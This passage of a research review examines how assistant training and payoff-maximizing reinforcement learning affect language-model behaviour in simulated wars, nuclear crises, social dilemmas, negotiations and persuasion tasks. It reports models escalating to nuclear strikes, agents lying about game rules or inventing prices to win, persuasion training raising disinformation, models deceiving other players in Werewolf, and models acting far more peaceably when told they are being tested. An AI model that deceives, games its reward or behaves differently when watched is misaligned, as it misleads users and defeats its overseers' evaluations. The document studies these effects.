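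If a model only avoids output that looks harmful, it should avoid violent words even when nobody would be hurt, but it may escalate freely through respectable-sounding means such as sanctions or an arms build-up. A model that prefers peace should also be willing to make concessions and sign agreements.

Some models do react to wording. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on questions about lawful military conduct. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about weapons control status (the orders that govern when a unit may fire), apparently because of the terminology. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost nothing, so assistant training doesn't always produce this reaction.

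### Eight nations and one base model

The claim that preference training restrains models in a crisis draws heavily on one early experiment. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations over 14 days, with copies of one model running all eight. The nations were simplified, anonymous versions of real countries, and some wanted to overturn the world order that others wanted to keep. Each day, every nation could send messages and choose up to three other actions. The full list had 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack.

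The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation's daily escalation score is the sum of the scores for its actions that day. The table shows averages over ten runs of the neutral scenario, which started without any attack. The middle columns are percentages of all actions.

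| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violence | Nuclear strikes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 11.6 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 19.1 |

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4 never used violence in this scenario, but milder steps still gave it a score of 9.8. All the models also tended to build up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. One would expect this if training had discouraged violence but not rivalry.

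GPT-4-Base, the only base model, used nuclear weapons about 20 times per simulation, compared with about once for GPT-3.5. Nuclear strikes account for more than half of the base model's escalation score. GPT-3.5 still had a slightly higher average score, because about half of its score came from posturing. The average therefore hides the difference in nuclear use, which matters most here. Chat-tuned models also differed widely from one another, with GPT-3.5 scoring more than four times as high as Claude 2.0.

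The nuclear strikes are weak evidence that preference training causes restraint. GPT-4-Base lacked instruction training as well as RLHF, so comparing it with assistant models does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Its 7% share of nuclear actions is also not far from the roughly 4% expected if it had picked at random from the 27 available actions. One of the model's justifications for a nuclear attack ended "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers also had to omit the list of past actions from its prompt to save space, although they report that varying the prompt made no significant difference.

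A partial replication points to instruction training as a possible explanation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions but, by their account, has had no RLHF. They expected it to escalate faster than the original models, but its average score was only 6.4, and about 0.25% of its actions were nuclear, close to GPT-3.5's share. Asking it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score to 2.8 and eliminated nuclear strikes. Mistral is a different and much smaller model than GPT-4, so these results can't establish how GPT-4 would behave with instruction training alone, but they show that a model can largely avoid nuclear strikes in this simulation without preference training.

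### A nuclear crisis with and without a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a game in which restraint could be a disadvantage. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in total. The players led two fictional nuclear powers, one with better technology and more warheads, the other with a far larger army. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time.

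The actions formed an escalation ladder with 30 steps. The models saw only the descriptions, while the game used the numbers.

| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, demonstrations and threats |
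| 450 | Limited nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 to 725 | Wider nuclear attacks |
| 850 to 950 | Threat to destroy cities, then a final warning |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

The side that chose the higher step generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that held back while its opponent climbed would therefore lose. A nuclear-level choice carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that moved it up by one to three steps.

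Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. The table's win counts exclude self-play, but its last three columns include it. Those columns show how often each model reached a given level, in percent.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Nuclear use (450+) | Threat to cities (850+) | All-out war |
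|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 changed most between the conditions. Without a deadline, its median highest step per game was 175 and it used nuclear weapons in 17% of games, while with a deadline the median was 900 and it used them in every game. It was far from pacifist even without a deadline, since step 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. But against a copy of itself, it played 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear signal, although one side was slowly losing territory.

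In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 held back for most of the first 18 turns, then launched several nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. An accident escalated these strikes into all-out war. In another game, an accident also led to all-out war after GPT-5.2 had issued a final warning. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war itself, and Gemini was the only model that did.

Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the story around it. The games without a deadline were about alliance leadership or a rising power challenging a declining one. In one of the deadline scenarios, an attack was imminent and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the government faced destruction and had to consider all options. GPT-5.2 reached 950 or higher in the first-strike scenario, but only 450 to 725 in a contest over minerals whose text never mentioned nuclear weapons. That contest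 still produced more escalation than most games without a deadline, which suggests that time pressure or the contest's winner-takes-all rule also mattered.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and seven other models on fixed scenarios, using multiple-choice questions about what a state should do, with and without added sentences. GPT-5.2 chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 4.2 percentage points more often when the added sentences said that the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This increase is small compared with the jump in Payne's games, although a single question lacks the mounting losses of a long crisis. Across all the models, five runs of the same escalation question produced identical answers only 43% of the time, so Payne's two GPT-5.2 games per deadline scenario are weak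 evidence for differences between scenarios.

### A threshold rather than a prohibition

Payne hypothesizes that RLHF taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, because human raters reward replies that look harmless. Since the model did escalate under a deadline, he suggests that the training set a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition. He also sees signs of the training in how GPT-5.2 escalated, since it stopped short of choosing all-out war and, in its private reasoning, limited the strikes to military targets.

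Stopping short of all-out war is weak evidence, because once either side had used nuclear weapons, a final warning counted for nearly as much territory as all-out war. The limits on targets are stronger evidence, because the game gave no reward for them.

GPT-5.2's early restraint could also have been a misjudgment. It underestimated opponents' next actions by 43 points on average, and a player that expects a mild opponent has less reason to escalate. Strategy may also partly explain the change under a deadline, because a player near the end of a game has less retaliation to fear. These explanations don't require a trained aversion to violence, but they don't account for GPT-5.2's continued restraint in games where it recognized that opponents were exploiting it.

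Payne says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that RLHF caused GPT-5.2's restraint, because the training details are secret and the base models may differ. Claude's results make the hypothesis harder to defend. Claude has also had assistant training, from the company that collected the Helpful and Harmless data, yet its median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline. In the game against its own copy, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Assistant training in general is therefore not enough to produce GPT-5.2's restraint. The companies may have penalized different things, or one model may be more likely to treat a simulated war as fiction.

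Assistant training could even encourage escalation by teaching a model to play its assigned role. In one game Claude reasoned that, as the aggressor, "I must press my advantage decisively now", and cited the scenario's line that the opportunity might not come again. In the multiple-choice questions, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although the situations were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the differences between roles may reflect the states' real nuclear doctrines.

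### Harmless output or a preference for peace

In Payne's 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 accepted slow defeat without offering even a symbolic gesture. This looks more like avoiding escalation than seeking a settlement, although a player might reasonably withhold concessions for fear of inviting further demands.

An older comparison with people shows a similar split. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had teams of national-security experts, 214 people in all, respond to a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams. All three models were more likely than the experts to prefer holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were not more cautious overall, because they were also more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon select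 targets automatically.

A model's restraint in a crisis can also be a poor guide to whether it will accept cooperative agreements. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis and never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A model may refuse an agreement without opposing arms control, however. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead.

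In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. To examine which facts drive a model's restraint, he varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. In half the trials, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. Adding that sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

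After adjustment for the narrower range of scores, the sentence hardly changed the weight the models gave to civilian casualties and reduced the weight they gave to military casualties. Both should have gained weight if the sentence had made the models care more about human life. The chance of success and domestic support also mattered less. The factors that lost weight were mostly reasons in favour of war, which fits an effort to give an acceptable answer at least as well as a stronger preference for peace. But the sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so a helpful assistant may have taken it as a request to display those values.

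Even without that sentence, high civilian casualties made the models much less willing to go to war. Every version of the question proposed a full-scale war, so an aversion to violent words alone can't explain why the answers depended on the number of victims. The models' restraint depends partly on the consequences, but also on the role, the stakes and whether the prompt announces a test. It can also depend on the language. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

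To settle the cause, a developer would need to train two copies of one instruction-trained model with the same preference optimization, but leave the judgments that penalize violence out of one copy's data. Both copies would then play the same crisis against a fixed opponent, with and without a deadline. If only the copy trained on those judgments held back, the penalty on violence would be the cause, and adding the deadline would show whether that penalty had set a threshold. Repeating the game with bland names for the attacks but the same stated death tolls would test whether the model was avoiding the words or the deaths.

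## Training agents to maximize their own payoff

In the experiments so far, the rewards for selfish or aggressive play were only words in a prompt. Payoff training makes the agent's own score the training reward. This often weakens an assistant's habit of cooperating, as one would expect when a social dilemma rewards defection. But the result depends on how the other players respond and on what exactly the developer rewards.

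### How training changes the odds of cooperating

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model that entered the current stage of training, which keeps it from losing other abilities, such as writing coherent text. With this penalty, reinforcement learning has the same ideal end point as preference optimization, and β is again the strength of the penalty. With only two options, the earlier formula simplifies to

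new odds of cooperating = old odds × exp(gap/β),

where the odds are the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting, and the gap is the reward for cooperating minus the reward for defecting.

Suppose a model initially cooperates 50% of the time, so its odds of cooperating are 1, and assistant training favours cooperation with a scaled gap (gap/β) of +2. The odds rise to e², about 7.4, so the assistant cooperates 88% of the time. A developer then trains the assistant to maximize its own payoff in a setting where defection pays better, with a scaled gap of −3. The odds fall to e² × e⁻³ = e⁻¹, about 0.37, so the agent cooperates 27% of the time. If the scaled gap were −1 instead, the odds would fall to e, about 2.7, and the agent would still cooperate 73% of the time.

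Since the scaled gaps add up, assistant training gives cooperation a fixed initial advantage, which payoff training can eliminate. For the 73% agent, the temptation to defect was small relative to the penalty, so someone who tested only that agent might wrongly conclude that its cooperation is robust.

The calculation assumes that training reaches its ideal end point, that the rewards stay fixed, and that the second penalty keeps the agent close to the assistant. If the penalty instead kept the agent close to the model from before assistant training, the head start would disappear, and a scaled gap of −3 would leave only 5% cooperation.

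Without any penalty, even a small advantage for defection eventually drives cooperation to zero, and the model's earlier habits only affect how long this takes. In the simplest case, a single number sets the probability of cooperating and training follows the average gradient. Cooperation then takes nearly twice as long to fall to 10% from 88% as from 50%. From 99.9% it takes about 77 times as long as from 50%, because the model so rarely tries defecting that training has little to reinforce. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so a very strong habit of cooperating can survive because the agent never discovers defection.

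However, training an agent to maximize its own payoff doesn't always favour defection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with an 80% chance of another round, cooperating with a Grim Trigger partner earns 10 points on average, while defecting earns 3. An agent that learns against such a partner should learn to cooperate because doing so raises its own payoff. But if two agents learn at the same time, neither starts with a partner that reliably rewards cooperation.

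### Two learners in a social dilemma

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents in three games. They tried open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and ran their most detailed experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. The first game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the options labelled A and B. In the second, players divided hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item was worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both players knew all the values.

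The third game, Trust-and-Split, added conversation and private information. Each player secretly received rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand valued each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other valued each at 1. The players exchanged messages, then each stated how many coins they wanted. If they asked for more than ten in total, the game divided the coins in proportion to their demands.

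The best joint strategy is to be honest about the hands and give every coin to the winner. Each player wins half the time, so both average 50 points per round. If both always demand everything, each player gets five coins, worth 50 points when it wins and 5 when it loses, an average of 27.5.

In ordinary multi-agent training, each agent learns from its own score as if its partner were a fixed part of the environment. Trained this way, every model family ended up playing greedily in every game, regardless of how it played at first. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing into it, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. The experiment included no base models, so it can't show how much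 of the initial cooperation came from assistant training.

In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents were still honest about their hands. They told each other who had won, and then both demanded all the coins. Honesty did not lower their payoffs, because a partner that always demands everything ignores the message.

The messages mattered more when Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed opponent, the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the agent was earning more than its opponent, and the gap kept growing. In some conversations it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model went along with this. The false claim may have begun as a mistake, since training reinforces an error that raises the agent's payoff just as it reinforces a deliberate lie. Either way, agents stayed honest only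 where false claims gained them nothing.

### Accounting for the other learner

Ordinary training ignores the fact that an agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns. Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes this into account. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

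own advantage + w × partner's advantage × sum of own past advantages,

where w sets the weight of the extra term, and recent advantages count for more than old ones.

Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 3, and w is 1. If the agent has recently been doing well, with a sum of +2, the expression comes to −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, and training reinforces cooperation. If it has been doing badly, with a sum of −2, the expression is −1 − 3 × 2 = −7, and training discourages cooperation. The agent learns to help partners when it has been doing well and to stop when it hasn't, which is roughly tit for tat.

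The agent is still trained to maximize its own score. The extra term follows from the assumption that the partner is more likely to choose actions that earn it a higher score, so the agent gains in the long run by making cooperation benefit its partner. Calculating this term requires the partner's advantages during training, but the trained agent plays without them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way earned 2.96 points per round with each other, compared with 1.0 when the researchers removed the extra term. In the game with hats, books and balls, they earned about 110 points, 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for greedy play. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents trained with three different objectives.

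| Training | With an agent of the same kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' scores added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the combined score played almost perfectly together, but a greedy agent could exploit them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less together but were harder to exploit. When paired with unconditional cooperators, they earned 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1. This gap may come entirely from the two of eight training runs that ended in greedy play, rather than from mild exploitation across all eight. If the agents from those two runs treated cooperators as an ordinary greedy agent does, the agents from the other six shared almost equally with their partners, at about 43 points each.

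The researchers then trained a new agent to maximize its own score against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, which retaliates, and the new agent learned to cooperate. The same reward had led an earlier agent to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. A company training a negotiating agent should therefore expect different results depending on whether the agent's training partners give in easily or reciprocate, even if the reward is the same.

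Reciprocal play, however, was much harder to produce than greedy play. In the game with hats, books and balls, it appeared only when agents also trained against older versions of themselves. With OLMo 3, a model from a different family, all three attempts in Trust-and-Split broke down after about 400 steps, and the output became malformed. The standard method produced greedy play in every model family.

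### Harder bargaining

Many companies will want agents that get good terms for the people they represent. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary assistants are bad at this because training has made them open, agreeable and eager to reach consensus. Their training method, SocialRL, rewards a small chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for the quality of the deal it gets for its user.

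The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of six tasks. In Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo, players divide items they value differently. In Craigslist and Marketplace, they haggle over a price. In Job Interview, they negotiate five terms of employment, and in Calendar, the agent finds a meeting time for its user. The table gives the agent's utility on each task, from 0 to 1. The last two columns show OpenAI models without this training.

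| Task | Original model | After SocialRL | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.491 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.540 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.588 | 0.590 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.673 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.708 |

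The original model often seemed to treat any agreement as a success. In one Craigslist game, the seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer's private target was $209. The original model opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained model offered $150, then $165, refused $250 and settled at $190. As a buyer on Craigslist, the original model also mentioned its private target in 53% of its messages. In Marketplace, 62% of its opening messages revealed the most it could pay or otherwise gave away its budget, and training almost eliminated this.

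Reinforcement learning could not produce the change on Craigslist by itself. The original model opened below its own target in only 3% of games, so training had few low offers to reinforce. The researchers first had to fine-tune it on examples, which raised this share to 71%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78%. As in the calculation with a starting rate of 99.9%, payoff training can leave a habit in place because the model rarely tries anything else.

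A buyer can get a better price without cooperating less. In the two price tasks, the buyer's and seller's shares of the bargaining range always add up to 1 when they reach a deal within it. A buyer who pays less takes money from the seller but leaves the pair's total unchanged, whereas mutual defection in a social dilemma leaves both players worse off. Harder bargaining reduces cooperation in that sense when it prevents deals both sides would have preferred or makes them miss trades that would have helped both.

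After training on Calendar, the agent accepted the user's least preferred available slot less often, but it also scheduled fewer meetings. It scheduled a meeting in 74% of games, compared with 92% before training on that task. (The earlier figure comes from a copy trained on Marketplace, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the original model.) The agent's utility was zero both when it scheduled no meeting and when it accepted the worst slot, so refusing that slot did not lower its utility. The share of games ending with zero utility fell from 63% to 35%. Before training, 8% of games ended with no meeting, so the other 55% must have ended in the worst slot. After training, 26% ended with no meeting and 9% in the worst slot.

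The share of games that gave the user something rose from 37% to 65%, so the agent mostly turned bad meetings into better ones. But the share that ended without a meeting rose by 18 percentage points, and the person who asked to meet would presumably have preferred an inconvenient time to no meeting.

In Deal-or-No-Deal, by contrast, the agent trained to maximize its own payoff failed to reach a deal in 0.5% of games, compared with 4.5% for a version that had learned only from examples. An agent can hold out for more and still reach more agreements, at least if it also learns when to accept. The utility figures measure only what the agent got, so on their own they can't show whether it made better trades or took a larger share of the same total.

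The trained agents also became more polite in CaSiNo, where the share of polite messages rose from 16% to 59%, while firm statements such as "final offer" rose from 1% to 11%. A friendly manner is therefore weak evidence that an agent will make concessions. Some of the bargaining was dishonest. On Craigslist, the agent cited the prices of comparable items although the task gave it none, so it must have invented some of them. These references became common after fine-tuning on examples, before any reinforcement learning, so the payoff reward did not introduce them.

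The results support the claim that SocialRL made this model a tougher negotiator, but they don't show that assistant training had made it soft. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 have also had assistant training, yet they scored 0.804 and 0.985 on Marketplace without SocialRL, compared with 0.174 for the small model. Hua and colleagues found that frontier models also gave up contested positions after little resistance, so agreeableness may well reduce their payoffs. But much of the small model's weakness could be a lack of skill, since a negotiator can reveal its budget without meaning to be generous.

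### Competing for an audience

An agent can also earn its reward by persuading people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two chat models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each message had a factual source: a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful.

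For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 readers, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned the writing model on the message that the majority chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict the thoughts that readers wrote down before choosing.

This is supervised fine-tuning on winning examples, and it differs from preference optimization mainly in what the judges want. An assistant's raters choose the more helpful reply, while El and Zou's simulated customers chose the product they would rather buy. Training that follows judges' choices can therefore encourage or undermine honesty, depending on what the judges notice and reward.

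El and Zou measured success by again using simulated readers to compare each trained model's messages with the original model's. They measured harm by having GPT-4o check each message for problems such as claims that the source did not support. Human evaluators validated these checks. The table gives results for text feedback in percent. A win rate of 50 means no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Harm | Before | After |
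|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | Disinformation | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | Disinformation | 7.8 | 5.5 |

El and Zou also found that both models produced more populist rhetoric in the election messages and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts was the only harm that fell.

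Some of the invented details were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't give the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article's figure was at least 78.

The abstract makes the effect sound larger than it was. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports is for Qwen's posts, where the rate went from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation.

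It is also unclear how much of the harm was necessary for success. When Qwen learned only from winning sales pitches, without the readers' thoughts, its win rate was 50.1%, practically no improvement. Yet misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, the largest proportional increase in the sales task. These counts are small. The main comparison is also only between trained models and the originals, so some of the increase could come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, whether or not the messages were winning ones. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much.

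The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants preferred pitches from the text-feedback version of Llama to those from the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated rate. The trained model misrepresented products in fewer than 3% of its pitches, so this result doesn't show that false claims persuaded participants.

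Training made the agents less honest, but more than nine in ten messages still contained no detected misrepresentation or disinformation. This was a much smaller change than the switch to greed in Piche and colleagues' games. Incentives may explain part of the difference. Demanding more coins raised an agent's score directly, while a false detail probably had only a slight effect on which message readers chose. The training was also short, with a single pass through the winning examples.

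### Games that reward deception

El and Zou's training produced false claims as a side effect. In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon, by contrast, each player has a secret role, and a minority have the task of misleading the others during discussions and votes. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used these games to train models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*.

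In the first experiments, a trained player faced fixed language models and received 1 point if its side won and 0 otherwise. This reward worked unreliably. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended training at about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. A win depends on many statements and votes by several players, so a single reward at the end carries little information about which of them helped.

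Rewarding a specific act of deception worked better. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf's side wins. The researchers rewarded the Minion for getting other players to vote for an innocent player of its choice instead of the werewolf. The share of votes that went to the chosen player rose for all five models, by between 2.1% (Qwen3-4B) and 28.7% (DeepSeek-7B).

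A win-or-lose reward could still work if a role's success depended heavily on one decision. Avalon's Assassin can win at the end of the game by correctly naming the player with the secret role of Merlin. An agent trained only in this role improved steadily, and its messages in the discussions and votes became shorter, apparently because it was saving its effort for the final guess.

Assistant training did not prevent these models from learning to mislead other players, but the games' rules allow this, as poker allows bluffing. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the same agents would deceive a user. They are better evidence about the effects of the training signal. A company that rewards an agent only for final profit may teach it less deception than one that rewards the intermediate steps of persuasion, because final profit is a harder signal to learn from. This may not hold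 for larger models or longer training, and the study seems unfinished, since it describes one of its training curves as a placeholder.

Zhang and colleagues also trained all the players on the honest side together, rewarding them for identifying the werewolves and coordinating their votes. In nine-player Werewolf, the team's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained team won 72% to 96% of its games against nine different models playing the werewolves. Reinforcement learning on measurable results can therefore make agents cooperate better with teammates as well as deceive opponents.

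### Rewards and examples chosen for moral play

If a selfish reward makes agents selfish, a different reward should make them behave differently under the same training. The Trust-and-Split results show this, since Piche and colleagues trained their greedy agents and unconditional cooperators in the same way except for the reward.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, took the reward from moral philosophy. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. It played either against a fixed tit-for-tat strategy or against another learning agent. Their rewards included these three:

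| Reward | What it pays in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | The agent's own points |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Deontological (based on duty) | A penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, otherwise nothing |

Under the odds formula, these rewards should lead to different play. In the current round alone, defecting earns the agent 1 more point than cooperating, whatever the partner does, so the selfish gap is −1. Cooperating raises the combined score by 2 in either case, from 4 to 6 with a cooperative partner and from 2 to 4 with a defector, so the utilitarian gap is +2. With a penalty strength of 1, a model that starts at 50% cooperation would end at 27% under the selfish reward and 88% under the utilitarian one. The deontological reward favours cooperation only after the partner has cooperated. After a defection the gap is zero, so this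 reward alone should not change how the model plays in that situation.

This calculation leaves out later rounds, which matter against tit for tat. Over two rounds against tit for tat, an agent earns 6 points by cooperating in both and 5 by defecting in both, so even a selfish agent that looks ahead has a reason to cooperate.

Tennant and colleagues report that agents trained with the moral rewards learned the corresponding strategies, and that moral training could also make an agent give up a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. The researchers prompted the agents to choose whatever would score the most points, regardless of the reward used in training, so the moral training had to override the literal instruction. This helps separate the effect of training from obedience to a prompt, although the evidence comes from a very small model in a simple game.

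Lu and colleagues reached a similar result by fine-tuning GPT-4o, without reinforcement learning or prompts to be selfish. They wrote down two sets of preferences, calculated the best strategy in economic games under each, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the reasoning and choices that resulted from each set. One copy learned to maximize its own payoff, and the other learned to weigh its own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea that goes back to Kant.

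Economists usually write this second kind of preference as

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same,

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the moral question. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating costs the player 1 point whatever the other player does, but universal cooperation gives each player 2 points more than universal defection. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when 2κ > 1 − κ, that is, when κ is above one third. A selfish player has a κ of 0, and the agent can move from defection to cooperation without any concern for the other player's payoff as such.

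Both copies became more consistent than the original GPT-4o, each in line with its own preferences. Both were trained the same way, so the difference between them came from the examples. *The Memory Curse* had also raised cooperation with a modest amount of fine-tuning, but nearly all its examples ended in cooperation. Lu and colleagues' experiment is more informative because the same procedure produced both a selfish agent and a moral one.

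These results are evidence that outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't inherently undermine cooperation. Whose outcome the training rewards and which partners the agent learns with matter more. But the results don't make selfish training less likely in practice, because a company that pays for a trading or negotiating agent will usually reward its own profit and has no obvious reason to reward a competitor's.

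More cooperation between agents is not always desirable. In a simulated market with two sellers and a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o cooperated most with its competitor, at customers' expense, by setting the highest prices, which were close to those of a monopoly. Lu and colleagues' moral agent set the lowest prices.

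## Whether payoff training spreads and assistant training survives

A company that trains an agent to bargain may use the same model for other work. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, ordinary payoff training made agents greedy in the games they trained on. An agent trained to bargain could be ruthless in its market but considerate everywhere else, or it could become more selfish in general. How far the new behaviour spreads is a separate question from whether earlier assistant training survives. Assistant training could lose its effect in the trained task, where the new reward may oppose it, and still shape behaviour in situations the new reward doesn't cover.

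### From a prisoner's dilemma to other choices

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximize a model's payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect. They then compared it with the original model on three measures that were not part of the training.

One was the dictator game. Another was social value orientation, which measures how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff. For example, a person might choose between 85 points for each player, 100 for themselves and 50 for the other, or 85 for themselves and 15 for the other. The first choice is prosocial, the second is individualistic, and the third is competitive, because it gives up 15 points just to put the other player further behind. The third measure, the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry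 Questionnaire, asks people how far they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they are special or that they want their rivals to fail.

The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original. Its reward depended only on points in one game, so this is direct evidence that payoff training can spread.

It is less clear how far the change went. The dictator game and the social value items closely resemble the prisoner's dilemma, because each offers a choice between amounts for oneself and for someone else. A model that had only learned to pick the largest number for itself would seem more selfish on both, but might treat a customer the same as before. The questionnaire is less like the training, but it measures only how a model describes itself. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the training can shift latent social preferences. The results fit that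 reading, but a learned rule about points would explain two of the three measures just as well.

An agent trained against a cooperative opponent learns to exploit it, so the result shows whether exploitation spreads to other tasks. An agent that maximized its payoff among reciprocators might carry over quite different habits. Comparing the trained model with the original can't separate the effect of the selfish reward from the effect of training on a numerical game. It would help to train another copy in the same game to raise both players' combined score. If that copy also gave less in the dictator game, the selfish reward could not be the reason.

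### Bad code and bad character

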